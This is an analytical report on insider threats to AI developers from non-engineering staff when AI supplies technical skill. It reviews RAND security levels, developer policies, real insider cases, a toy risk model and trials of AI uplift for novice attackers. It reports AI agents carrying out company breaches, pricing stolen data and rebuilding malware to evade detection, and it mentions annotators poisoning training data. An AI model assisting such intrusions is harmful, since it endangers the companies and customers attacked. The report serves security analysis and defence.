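# Cleaners, Contractors, Annotators and Vendors as Insider Threats to AI Developers When AI Supplies the Technical Skill

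## Who these insiders are, what they can reach, and where attacker rankings place them

Companies that build large AI models depend on many people who don't write code for them. Cleaners and guards work in the offices at night, technicians replace failed parts in data centers that may belong to another firm, contract workers label the examples that models learn from, and recruiters and help-desk staff have accounts on internal systems. Each of these people is an insider, meaning someone who could use authorized access to premises, equipment, systems or information to do harm. Insiders whose jobs require no skill in software, security or machine learning are non-engineering insiders, regardless of who employs them.

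Most cleaners, contractors, annotators and vendors are trustworthy. Employers also had a practical reason to worry less about them than about engineers, since those who could walk up to a server usually did not know what to do with it. AI assistants can now explain an unfamiliar system to anyone who asks, or write code for it. Does a person with access but no technical training become a serious threat once AI supplies the training?

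Part of the answer is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than the same person could with ordinary sources. AI advice does not give a person physical access or an account, so the other part is reach, which is the rooms, devices, accounts and data that a person can get to in their normal work.

### Four groups and their reach

Premises staff (cleaners, guards, maintenance crews) can enter many rooms but usually have little or no account access. They pass desks, whiteboards, printers and unattended machines, often when nobody else is around. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's technical secrets. Several of them, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or carrying off a storage device, depend more on being in the room than on computer skill.

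Data-center technicians, hardware suppliers' staff and cloud operators' employees come closest to the machines that hold the models. The label "non-engineering" fits them loosely, because a technician who swaps processors all day knows a good deal about hardware even if he has never trained a model. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that weak attackers would find it much harder to compromise the hardware supply chain than the software one, because attacking hardware requires physical access, manufacturing relationships or a long presence on site. People in this group already have at least one of these.

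Data annotators write, label or rank the examples that train or test a model. Most work for outsourcing firms and may never enter the developer's offices, yet their work goes straight into the training data. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can get access to a model before its public release. OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Many evaluators are engineers, but they belong in this group because, like annotators, they usually work for someone other than the developer.

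Office and support staff have accounts that give them access to calendars, shared documents, chat channels and customer records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such access can also expose research, because email attachments, chat logs and collaboration tools accumulate descriptions of it over time. They also report that security practitioners at AI companies worry that internal AI tools with broad permissions might show users material they have no right to open. In that case, AI would widen a person's access, whether or not it also added to their skill.

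### What there is to take, and why size matters

Security discussions usually start with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study on which the 2026 one builds, focuses on weights because they are so expensive to produce. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

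The weights of a frontier model also run to terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Developers can also limit the number of places where they keep weights. At RAND's second security level and above, weights are stored only on servers, so a cleaner who steals a researcher's laptop should not find them on it. Most premises and office staff therefore have no direct access to the weights, and help from a chatbot does not change that.

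Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether before, during or after training, or when the model runs. They range from a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that fit in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

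Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen algorithmic insight in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

A training recipe, however, is worth little to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A guard who photographs a whiteboard would first have to pick the right one, then pass the picture to somebody who has all three resources. AI could plausibly help the guard pick the whiteboard, but the guard would still need to find a buyer.

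The last items on the list are training data and unreleased models. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so theft tends to matter less than corruption. Annotators are well placed to carry out data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Unreleased models are usually more capable than anything on sale and sometimes lack the usual safety filters, and a person with an account on one can misuse it without stealing anything. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

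### RAND's scale of attackers

How much protection an asset needs depends on which attackers the security team wants to stop. RAND proposed five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which rank attacks by the people, time and money behind them. It matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks at the OC level with the same number. The 2026 study keeps both scales, with its own lists of measures for insights.

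| Attacker | People and skill | Time | Budget | Access at the start | Protection meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None | SL2 |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | None | SL3 |
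| OC3, insiders | Far less expertise and fewer resources than the ten | No figure | No figure | Significant access to sensitive resources | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | No figure; vast infrastructure and state support | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

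RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

RAND places insiders at OC3, alongside criminal hacking groups. It describes them as having significantly less expertise and fewer resources than the ten professionals, but significant access to sensitive resources. Its example is a senior member of the research team, whose position is very different from a cleaner's.

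A night cleaner is hard to place in the table. Her skill puts her at OC1 or below, but OC1 and OC2 attackers have no prior access to the organization, and she has a key. OC3 allows for access, but of a kind she lacks, such as a senior researcher's access to code. Her key lets her into the room where the code was written. An annotator at an outsourcing firm and a cloud provider's technician are just as hard to place. If AI help raised the cleaner's skill to OC2 (how far it does is a separate question), she would combine that skill with physical access, and the table has no row for that combination.

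RAND acknowledges that its scale is rough. The scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into a single ranking, and RAND invites readers to adjust it where their own threats differ. It places insiders and outside gangs together at OC3 because robust defense against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. That may well be true for a disgruntled researcher, but nobody has shown that it is true for a cleaner, whom a locked cabinet might stop at a small fraction of the cost.

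RAND's feasibility scores rate how likely an attacker at each level is to succeed with each type of attack against an average technology company with only basic security. Each score describes the most capable actor at that level, so an OC3 score is at best an upper limit on what a weaker insider could do. The 2024 list of attacks omits training-data poisoning because RAND was concerned with the theft of weights, and the 2026 list includes it only as a way to get secrets out. The scores are therefore of little use for assessing an annotator who wants to sabotage a model.

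All of this rests on expert judgment, not on a count of incidents. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, including two insider-threat specialists, and found general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk. The 20 experts in the 2026 study consistently put human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or tricking people) at the top of their concerns.

RAND also rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed credentials and social engineering, because these exploit the defender's carelessness. It gives a figure of 57 percent for employees who write passwords on sticky notes. A cleaner needs no technical skill to read a password stuck to a monitor, so AI adds nothing to that step, but it could help her a good deal more with whatever she tries next.

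### Whom developers count as insiders

Published threat models define insiders more narrowly than everyday usage does. A guide by Delaney and colleagues, which tells developers how to report on the risks of using their own models internally, defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or tamper with those models, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group. The guide excludes harm that insiders do without using access to internal models, so it doesn't cover a cleaner who copies research notes with advice from a public chatbot.

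The guide covers means, motive and opportunity. Under means, the developer should show how much its internal models add to what people can already do with public ones. This is a sensible way to judge an internal model, but it leaves out how much public AI helps non-engineering insiders, because public assistants are part of the baseline. A company could truthfully report that its internal model adds almost nothing, even if public AI had made its whole support staff more capable since the year before.

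Delaney and colleagues make the general point that arguments resting on an attacker's lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. The old assumption that a cleaner would not know what to do with a server is one such argument.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually specific about insiders for a developer's own document. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, addresses them most directly in its recommendations for when AI could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that even malicious employees and "other insiders with maximal levels of access" should then gain no significant help toward catastrophic harm, and it calls for controls on employees and contractors, up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan for that stage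 is to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders, among other things. Such logs would record an engineer's commands but not a guard taking photographs.

The protections already in place, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, have a smaller scope. In May 2025 the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders whom a state has compromised, which it called a minor revision. In a February 2026 risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, it wrote that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope because defending against them would take more than it had yet achieved. One of its original reasons for the exclusion was that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not much affect the risk. AI assistance could raise that number if it is small because few employees have the skill, but not if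 it is small because few have access to the systems that hold the weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its protections cover, defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request such access for a limited time. Because this definition does not depend on skill, AI help alone would not put an ordinary employee in the excluded group. A data-center technician who works on those systems could be in that group from his first day, even if he knows little about models. The current policy does not settle whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

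In a line that Delaney and colleagues quote, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". That wording is broad enough to include a cleaner or an annotator, but it does not specify how much insider access or skill the safeguards should withstand.

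## Office and support staff: how insiders without technical skill did harm by working with others

Office and support workers have done serious harm to employers and customers without any known help from AI. Some only looked up records their jobs already let them open. Others received offers from criminals who had the technical skill and wanted the access. The four cases below come from a cryptocurrency exchange, a social network, a broadcaster and a carmaker. None involves an AI developer, but support agents and partnerships managers at AI companies have similar accounts.

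| | Coinbase, 2024–25 | Twitter, 2014–15 | BBC, 2025 | Tesla, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Outsourced support agents | Partnerships manager, then an engineer | Reporter | Undisclosed |
| Reach | Customer records, support documents | Users' contact details and IP addresses; more for the engineer | An ordinary staff account and laptop | The company network |
| Skill needed | None beyond the job | None beyond the job | Almost none | Little: the malware came ready-made |
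| What outsiders supplied | Money, and the fraud itself | Money, and the names of targets | An offer to do the hacking for a share of the ransom | Malware, and an offer of $1 million |
| How it came to light | Company monitoring, then a ransom demand | A warning about the engineer, then an FBI investigation | The reporter told his employer | The employee told the company |
| Damage | Over 69,000 customers affected; $311.2 million paid in 2025 | Private data of government critics exposed | A reporter locked out for a time | None |

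### Coinbase's support agents

On May 11, 2025, an unknown sender emailed Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, claiming to have customers' account information and internal documents. The sender wanted $20 million to keep them private, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Four days later, Coinbase (2025) said in a filing with the US securities regulator that the sender appeared to have paid several support workers outside the United States, who collected the information from systems they used for their jobs.

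These workers could see customers' names, contact details, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, images of passports and driver's licenses, balances and past transactions. They could not access customers' funds, and they obtained no passwords or private keys (the codes that control a crypto wallet). The criminals used the customer information to pose as Coinbase employees and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The workers needed no skill beyond operating the customer-service software, and their accomplices ran the fraud.

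*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company that supplied support agents to Coinbase. The plaintiffs allege that an agent at its center in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024 and, with an accomplice, recruited colleagues. They say buyers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account and that the agent took up to 200 photographs on some days. Coinbase's offshore agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer White, so 25 photographs at the alleged price would have covered a year's pay.

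TaskUs says that the allegations have no merit, that only two of its employees stole customer data, and that the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff. The plaintiffs claim that team leaders took part, and that TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore because it could not identify everyone involved. They also date the first thefts about three months earlier than Coinbase does. *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New York narrowed the claims against TaskUs in July 2026.

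Before the ransom email arrived, Coinbase's security monitoring had flagged some of the agents for opening customer data without a business reason. The company fired them and warned customers whose information they might have seen. It concluded that the separate incidents belonged to one campaign only after it received the email. If the agents did photograph their screens, the monitoring could detect only the lookups, because no files were transferred.

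The theft affected more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase (2026) reported paying $311.2 million in cash over the incident in 2025, for voluntary reimbursements to customers and direct legal costs. The company's security team caught another contractor in 2025 who had improperly opened the data of about 30 customers, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*. It is unclear whether anyone paid for that data.

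### Twitter's partnerships manager and engineer

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 to bring influential people in the Middle East and North Africa onto the platform and handle their requests. According to Judge Daniel Bress's 2024 appeals-court opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Twitter gave partnerships managers like him a tool called Profile Viewer to assess verification requests and complaints about impostors. A manager who typed in a username could see that user's email address, phone number and IP address (the network address of the user's connection).

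In December 2014 Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch. Twitter did not allow employees to accept gifts worth more than $100, and Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. At the meeting the two men discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week after the meeting Abouammo looked up the account in Profile Viewer, and he did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. Binasaker emailed him a dossier on the account and, between February 2015 and early 2016, wired $300,000 in three payments.

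Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running and could see more user data than a partnerships manager like Abouammo. Alzabarah accessed the @mujtahidd account the day before Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015 and kept returning to it until at least September. Abouammo's tool may well have been enough to identify one critic, so perhaps Alzabarah was useful as much for still working at Twitter as for his wider access.

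Twitter received a warning about Alzabarah in late 2015 and questioned him that December. He fled to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. FBI agents did not interview Abouammo until October 2018, more than three years after he left the company. Prosecutors charged both men in 2019 with acting as unregistered Saudi agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, but they could try only Abouammo because Alzabarah had fled.

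Abouammo denied passing on what he had seen, and nobody produced a message in which he did. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (2022), Judge Edward Chen acknowledged that there was no direct evidence but found a good deal of circumstantial evidence. Binasaker had emailed Abouammo about two accounts, Abouammo had looked both of them up, and he admitted that Binasaker had pressed him to. The jury convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on five. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one of the six convictions, for falsifying an invoice, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The ruling did not affect the other five convictions.

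The breach of privacy may also have led to physical harm. At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia testified that her brother had been detained and tortured there because of his satirical Twitter account, and had since disappeared. Bress recounted her testimony but did not link the arrest to a particular lookup.

Access as broad as Abouammo's may have been common at Twitter. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that the company left insider threats "virtually unmonitored". His complaint concerns a later period, and the court did not rule on whether it was true.

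### A ransomware gang's offer to a BBC reporter

Ransomware gangs steal or lock up an organization's data and demand payment, and some recruit employees to let them in. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, BBC cyber correspondent Tidy describes an approach he received in July 2025. Someone claiming to recruit for the Medusa gang offered him 15 percent of any ransom, and later 25 percent, for his login details and security code. The gang would then break into the BBC's systems and extort the broadcaster for bitcoin. The recruiter also promised him a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

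Tidy played along after taking advice from a senior editor. The recruiter asked him about the BBC's network, then sent him code to run on his work laptop and asked him to report what appeared on the screen. The gang asked him to do nothing more technical than that. Tidy thought it had picked him because it wrongly assumed he was technically minded and had high-level access. As a reporter, he didn't have an IT administrator's privileges and couldn't answer the questions about the network, so the hackers would have had to work their way from his account to anything valuable.

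After three days of messages, Tidy stalled, and the hackers lost patience. His phone filled with requests to approve a login to his BBC account. Approving one would have let the hackers in, and the login would have looked normal to the BBC's security systems. Tidy called the security team, which disconnected him from everything as a precaution. The recruiter apologized, repeated the offer, and disappeared when Tidy stopped answering.

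### The attempt to recruit a Tesla employee

In 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, tried to recruit a Tesla employee to put malware into the company's network so that his group could copy data and threaten to publish it. He had met the employee years earlier and got back in touch over WhatsApp on July 16, according to Fortune (2020). He then traveled to California and made repeated trips to Nevada in August to win the employee over. The group would supply the malware. Prosecutors alleged that it planned to pay the employee $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*.

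The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. In conversations that the FBI monitored, the conspirators said they had hoped to extort $4 million. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021, and the FBI had stopped the scheme before he could do any damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The department did not name the company, but Elon Musk confirmed that it was Tesla. Because the employee's job is undisclosed, the case is weak evidence about which staff criminals prefer to approach. It is better evidence that these criminals, who had their own malware, wanted an insider to give them a way into the network.

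### What a partner costs the insider

Accepting an offer like those made to Tidy and the Tesla employee has several drawbacks for an insider, even though someone else does all the technical work. An insider who has his own plan but no partner has to find a partner first.

In all four cases the outsiders seem to have made the first approach, and some worked hard at it. Binasaker met Abouammo on a tour of Twitter's offices six months before giving him the watch. Kriuchkov spent about six weeks trying to recruit the Tesla employee. Medusa's recruiter wrote to Tidy, a stranger who was in fact a cybercrime reporter. An employee with a grievance whom no outsider had approached would have to look for a partner among strangers, any of whom might be a swindler or a police officer. When Tidy raised this worry, his contact sent him a link to the gang's darknet site and invited him to contact the gang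 on Tox, a secure messaging service.

The partner also wants most of the money. Medusa's best offer would have left the gang with 75 percent of the ransom. The $1 million offered in the Tesla case was a quarter of what the conspirators hoped to collect, so both groups offered the insider about the same share, though two offers are too few to show what is typical. The plaintiffs allege that the Coinbase agents were paid per picture, which left the buyers with everything they then took from customers.

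An insider can't go to court if the gang fails to pay, and the gang has little further need of him once he has handed over his login. Medusa offered Tidy the deposit to address this risk, but within days somebody was trying to get into his account without his agreement. The people who bought Coinbase's data also endangered their suppliers, because their ransom email led the company to connect incidents it had previously handled one by one.

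Working with someone else also leaves evidence. Prosecutors had the emailed dossier, the bank transfers and the direct messages between Abouammo and Binasaker on Twitter, although investigators never recovered the contents of the two men's WhatsApp messages because WhatsApp encrypts them. Abouammo had left Twitter by July 2015, but when Binasaker sent the second payment that month, Abouammo wrote back to ask whether he needed anything from the company.

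Finally, a partner or potential recruit may talk. Kriuchkov was jailed because the employee he tried to recruit told the company. An insider who brings in colleagues takes the same risk with each of them. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against TaskUs rely partly on what a former employee told them.

### What the public cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often employees accept such offers. The approaches to Tidy and the Tesla employee became public because both refused and reported them, whereas an employee who accepts and is never caught leaves no public trace. Medusa's recruiter told Tidy that insiders had helped the gang at a British healthcare company and an American emergency-services provider, but he was trying to recruit Tidy at the time. Tidy also mentions that police arrested an IT worker in Brazil for selling his login details to hackers and linked the sale to a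 loss of $100 million. Criminals evidently buy access from technical staff too, so the cases give no reason to think that office workers are easier to corrupt than engineers.

Companies also differ in what they have to disclose. Coinbase is publicly traded and reported the theft to its regulator within days of the ransom email. A privately held AI developer would not make the same filing to investors. The theft of customers' passport images might oblige it to notify them, but the theft of a few pages of research notes probably would not. An AI company could therefore have had a case like Coinbase's without the public hearing of it.

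### Lack of skill as a cost

Abouammo and the Coinbase agents did not need technical training, because their employers had already given them tools that made the lookup easy. Outsiders gave them a motive and, in Abouammo's case, told him which account to look at. AI developers have reason to worry about similar guidance. A recruiter or office manager who can open shared research documents may not know which are valuable, but a competitor or a foreign government could tell her. She could then photograph the pages. At the 200 pictures a day alleged in the TaskUs lawsuit, she could copy a long technical document in a day, but not the terabytes of a model's weights.

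AI help could make more difference to someone in the Tesla employee's position, because an assistant able to do the gang's technical work would let the insider act without the gang. Even without AI, an unskilled insider could get that work done by giving up most of the proceeds and trusting people who might cheat or expose him. These drawbacks probably deter some people, but they did not make the attack impossible. In the end, Tesla was protected because the employee turned down a large sum of money and reported the offer.

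## What AI assistance adds for a person who already has access

The technical work that a criminal gang offers an insider is only one part of an attack. Someone has to be willing to attack, reach the asset, know what is valuable, do the technical work, get the material out if the aim is theft, and stay undetected long enough to finish. AI assistants help greatly with some of these six requirements and are nearly useless for others.

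### What AI can and cannot do at each stage

AI does not supply a motive. At Coinbase, Twitter, the BBC and Tesla, outsiders supplied one, or tried to, by offering money. Debt or anger at an employer also comes from elsewhere, even if the person asks a chatbot for advice. AI may still affect willingness indirectly, because people who thought an act was beyond them may reconsider once it looks easy.

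An AI assistant also can't issue a badge. A guard whose key doesn't open the server room still can't get in after a weekend of computer security lessons. AI can explain how an unfamiliar company system works, so that someone with an account learns what they can already access with it. It can also help a person write a convincing request for more access, although a manager would still have to approve it.

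AI assistance probably helps untrained people most in working out what is valuable. An assistant can explain the equations in a photograph of a whiteboard, summarize a long document, or pick out the research folders from a list of file names. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who broke into companies with AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands on a computer and acts on the results. After each success, Anthropic's model Claude drafted a report estimating the dollar value of the stolen data. Secret research is harder to price than customer records because its value depends on what competitors already know. A public assistant could explain a training technique correctly but have no way to check whether rival laboratories already use it.

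AI can explain a system, plan the technical work, write code and troubleshoot it. Agents can also do the work themselves if it takes place on a computer. If the job involves opening a machine, the insider still needs steady hands, the right tools and time alone with it. An AI assistant could give him a good explanation of a photograph of the inside, but he would have to do the physical work himself.

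Getting the material out can be trivial or very hard, depending on its size. Someone who takes photographs can carry them out in a pocket, so AI adds nothing. In large digital thefts, AI can do much of the sorting and copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group the company links to Russian state espionage used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. But AI doesn't make a frontier model's weights any smaller, and it can't physically carry a drive out of the building.

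The same group had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild it if they did. An assistant has no comparable way to deal with cameras or a colleague who returns unexpectedly, because it can account for them only if the insider knows about them. Some misuse also stands out regardless of the insider's technical skill. For example, Coinbase's monitoring flagged support agents for opening customer records without a business reason.

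### A simple model

A rough calculation shows how the stages combine:

*Expected successes per year = headcount × share willing × reach × technical success × undetected*

The "share willing" is the fraction of a group who would make an attempt in a given year. The last three terms are probabilities. "Reach" is the chance that a willing person can get to the asset. "Technical success" covers knowing what is valuable, carrying out the act, and getting the material out, which are combined to keep the arithmetic short. "Undetected" means that nobody stops the attempt in time. The Coinbase agents succeeded by that definition, even though the company caught some of them. All the numbers in the table are invented.

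| Group | Headcount | Share willing | Reach | Technical success | Undetected | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Others, without AI | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Others, with AI | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Others, with AI and wider reach | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

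At these rates, the engineers would produce one successful attack in about 13 years and the others, without AI, one in almost 670. With AI, the others succeed ten times as often, but they still produce only a fifth as many successes as the engineers, despite being five times as numerous. They catch up if their reach also rises from 0.05 to 0.25, perhaps because the company leaves research folders open to all staff. If their reach stayed at 0.05, AI would have to raise their technical success to 1 for them to catch up.

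Engineers can use AI too. If it raised their technical success from 0.5 to 0.8, their figure would be 0.12, and the other groups would need even more reach to match it.

The chance of technical success is the product of the chances of success at three stages, so it would rise tenfold if AI slightly more than doubled the chance at each one. But if a person has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting the material out and AI doesn't change that, the chance of technical success can't exceed 1 in 10, however well AI handles the other two stages.

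*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. The models combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these inputs for one of the models. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. The insider calculation deserves even less confidence, because its result is proportional to the share of a company's staff who would be willing, and nobody knows that share.

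The calculation also wrongly treats the stages as independent. Someone who makes clumsy technical mistakes is more likely to set off an alarm, so help with the technical act also improves the odds of staying undetected. Willingness and reach are linked too, because outsiders who recruit insiders look for people with useful access, as those who paid Coinbase's support agents did. If every willing person in the table already had reach, the non-engineers with AI would produce 0.3 successes a year, compared with 0.15 for the engineers without AI, and the larger group would be the more dangerous one.

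People's willingness to try an attack may depend partly on whether it looks technically feasible. If AI made attacks look feasible enough to double the share of people who try, the expected number of successes would double even if no one became more skilled. The model also does not account for the size of the harm, so a stolen page of notes and a stolen set of weights each count as one success.

### Trials with novices

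The closest evidence on whether AI could raise the probability of technical success from 0.02 to 0.2 comes from hacking exercises, none of which tested insiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

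Participants attempted three complete attacks, each a chain of steps. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Almost everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. Most of these differences, including the speedup, were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

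AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on, but they couldn't separate the two. If motivation was part of the effect, that is some evidence that AI can make people more willing to persist with an attack, though volunteers in an experiment risk nothing by persisting.

These results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when processes hung. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had eight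 hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. They had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it, whereas the agent carried out the steps itself.

So 0.2 could be far too low for an unpatched system that nobody is watching. The challenges contained such systems, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which active defenders can detect and counter an attack. Their retest also included no novices. Researchers who prompt like amateurs may still be better than real amateurs at noticing when an agent has gone wrong, and some non-technical users would have trouble installing the agent.

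IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, and found sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less-skilled ones. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so those with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

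The evidence that AI helps beginners is clearer for tasks that involve interpreting something. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network data detected intrusions significantly better when they worked with a language model, which pointed out relevant features and explained them. That task was defensive, but an insider trying to understand an unfamiliar document needs similar help.

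### Attackers with little training

Police, security companies and AI developers have documented a growing number of real attackers who relied on AI. The cases below all involve outsiders, so they show how well the attackers did technically without legitimate access.

The man with the dollar estimates is among the clearest cases. Researchers at the security firm OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex from a server he had broken into. He often gave only vague instructions, and the agent found the weaknesses, wrote the code and collected the data. Help Net Security reports that the sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies but contain no confirmation that he made any money.

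Thai police say that a 26-year-old who left school after sixth grade spent months learning to hack from chatbots, hoping to delete five warrants for his own arrest. According to Thai Examiner's *Self taught Thai hacker learned the trade to access police data systems* (2026), he couldn't get into the police systems and turned to commercial websites with weaker security. He allegedly got one site, which sold game and phone credit, to record payments he hadn't made. Police arrested him in July 2026.

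When the police systems proved too hard, he could look for an easier victim, such as a phone-credit website. An insider at an AI company has only one target. He starts with some access to it, which may spare him the most difficult step, but he can't switch targets if the remaining defenses are too hard for him and his AI assistant.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied prompt logs attackers had left on computers and found that prior skill still largely determined what they could achieve. Unskilled users could get AI to build tools that technically worked, but could do little to update or improve them. Others had one skill and used AI to supply another. One French-speaking attacker knew how to run an intrusion but was at best an intermediate programmer. With AI-written tools, he scanned 9,180 internet-connected machines and took credentials and source code from 54 systems, according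 to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A data-center technician who knows the hardware but can't program would have a similar gap to fill.

News reports can make attackers sound less skilled than they are. In October 2026, Korean police announced seven arrests over attacks on about 90 organizations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes the alleged ringleader as a self-taught coder who hadn't majored in information technology. But he had worked as a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Police say the group used AI on 60 of its targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Because the case shows AI expanding what a trained attacker could do, it is poor evidence of what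 AI would add for a cleaner without that training.

AI developers' accounts of misuse have become more worrying over the past year. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) described attackers as adding AI to methods they already used. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that individuals had sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse. Nobody has published the number of beginners who tried and failed, so we can't calculate a success rate for the table from these cases.

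### Physical work

The evidence so far concerns work done on computers. For hands-on work, the best evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks.

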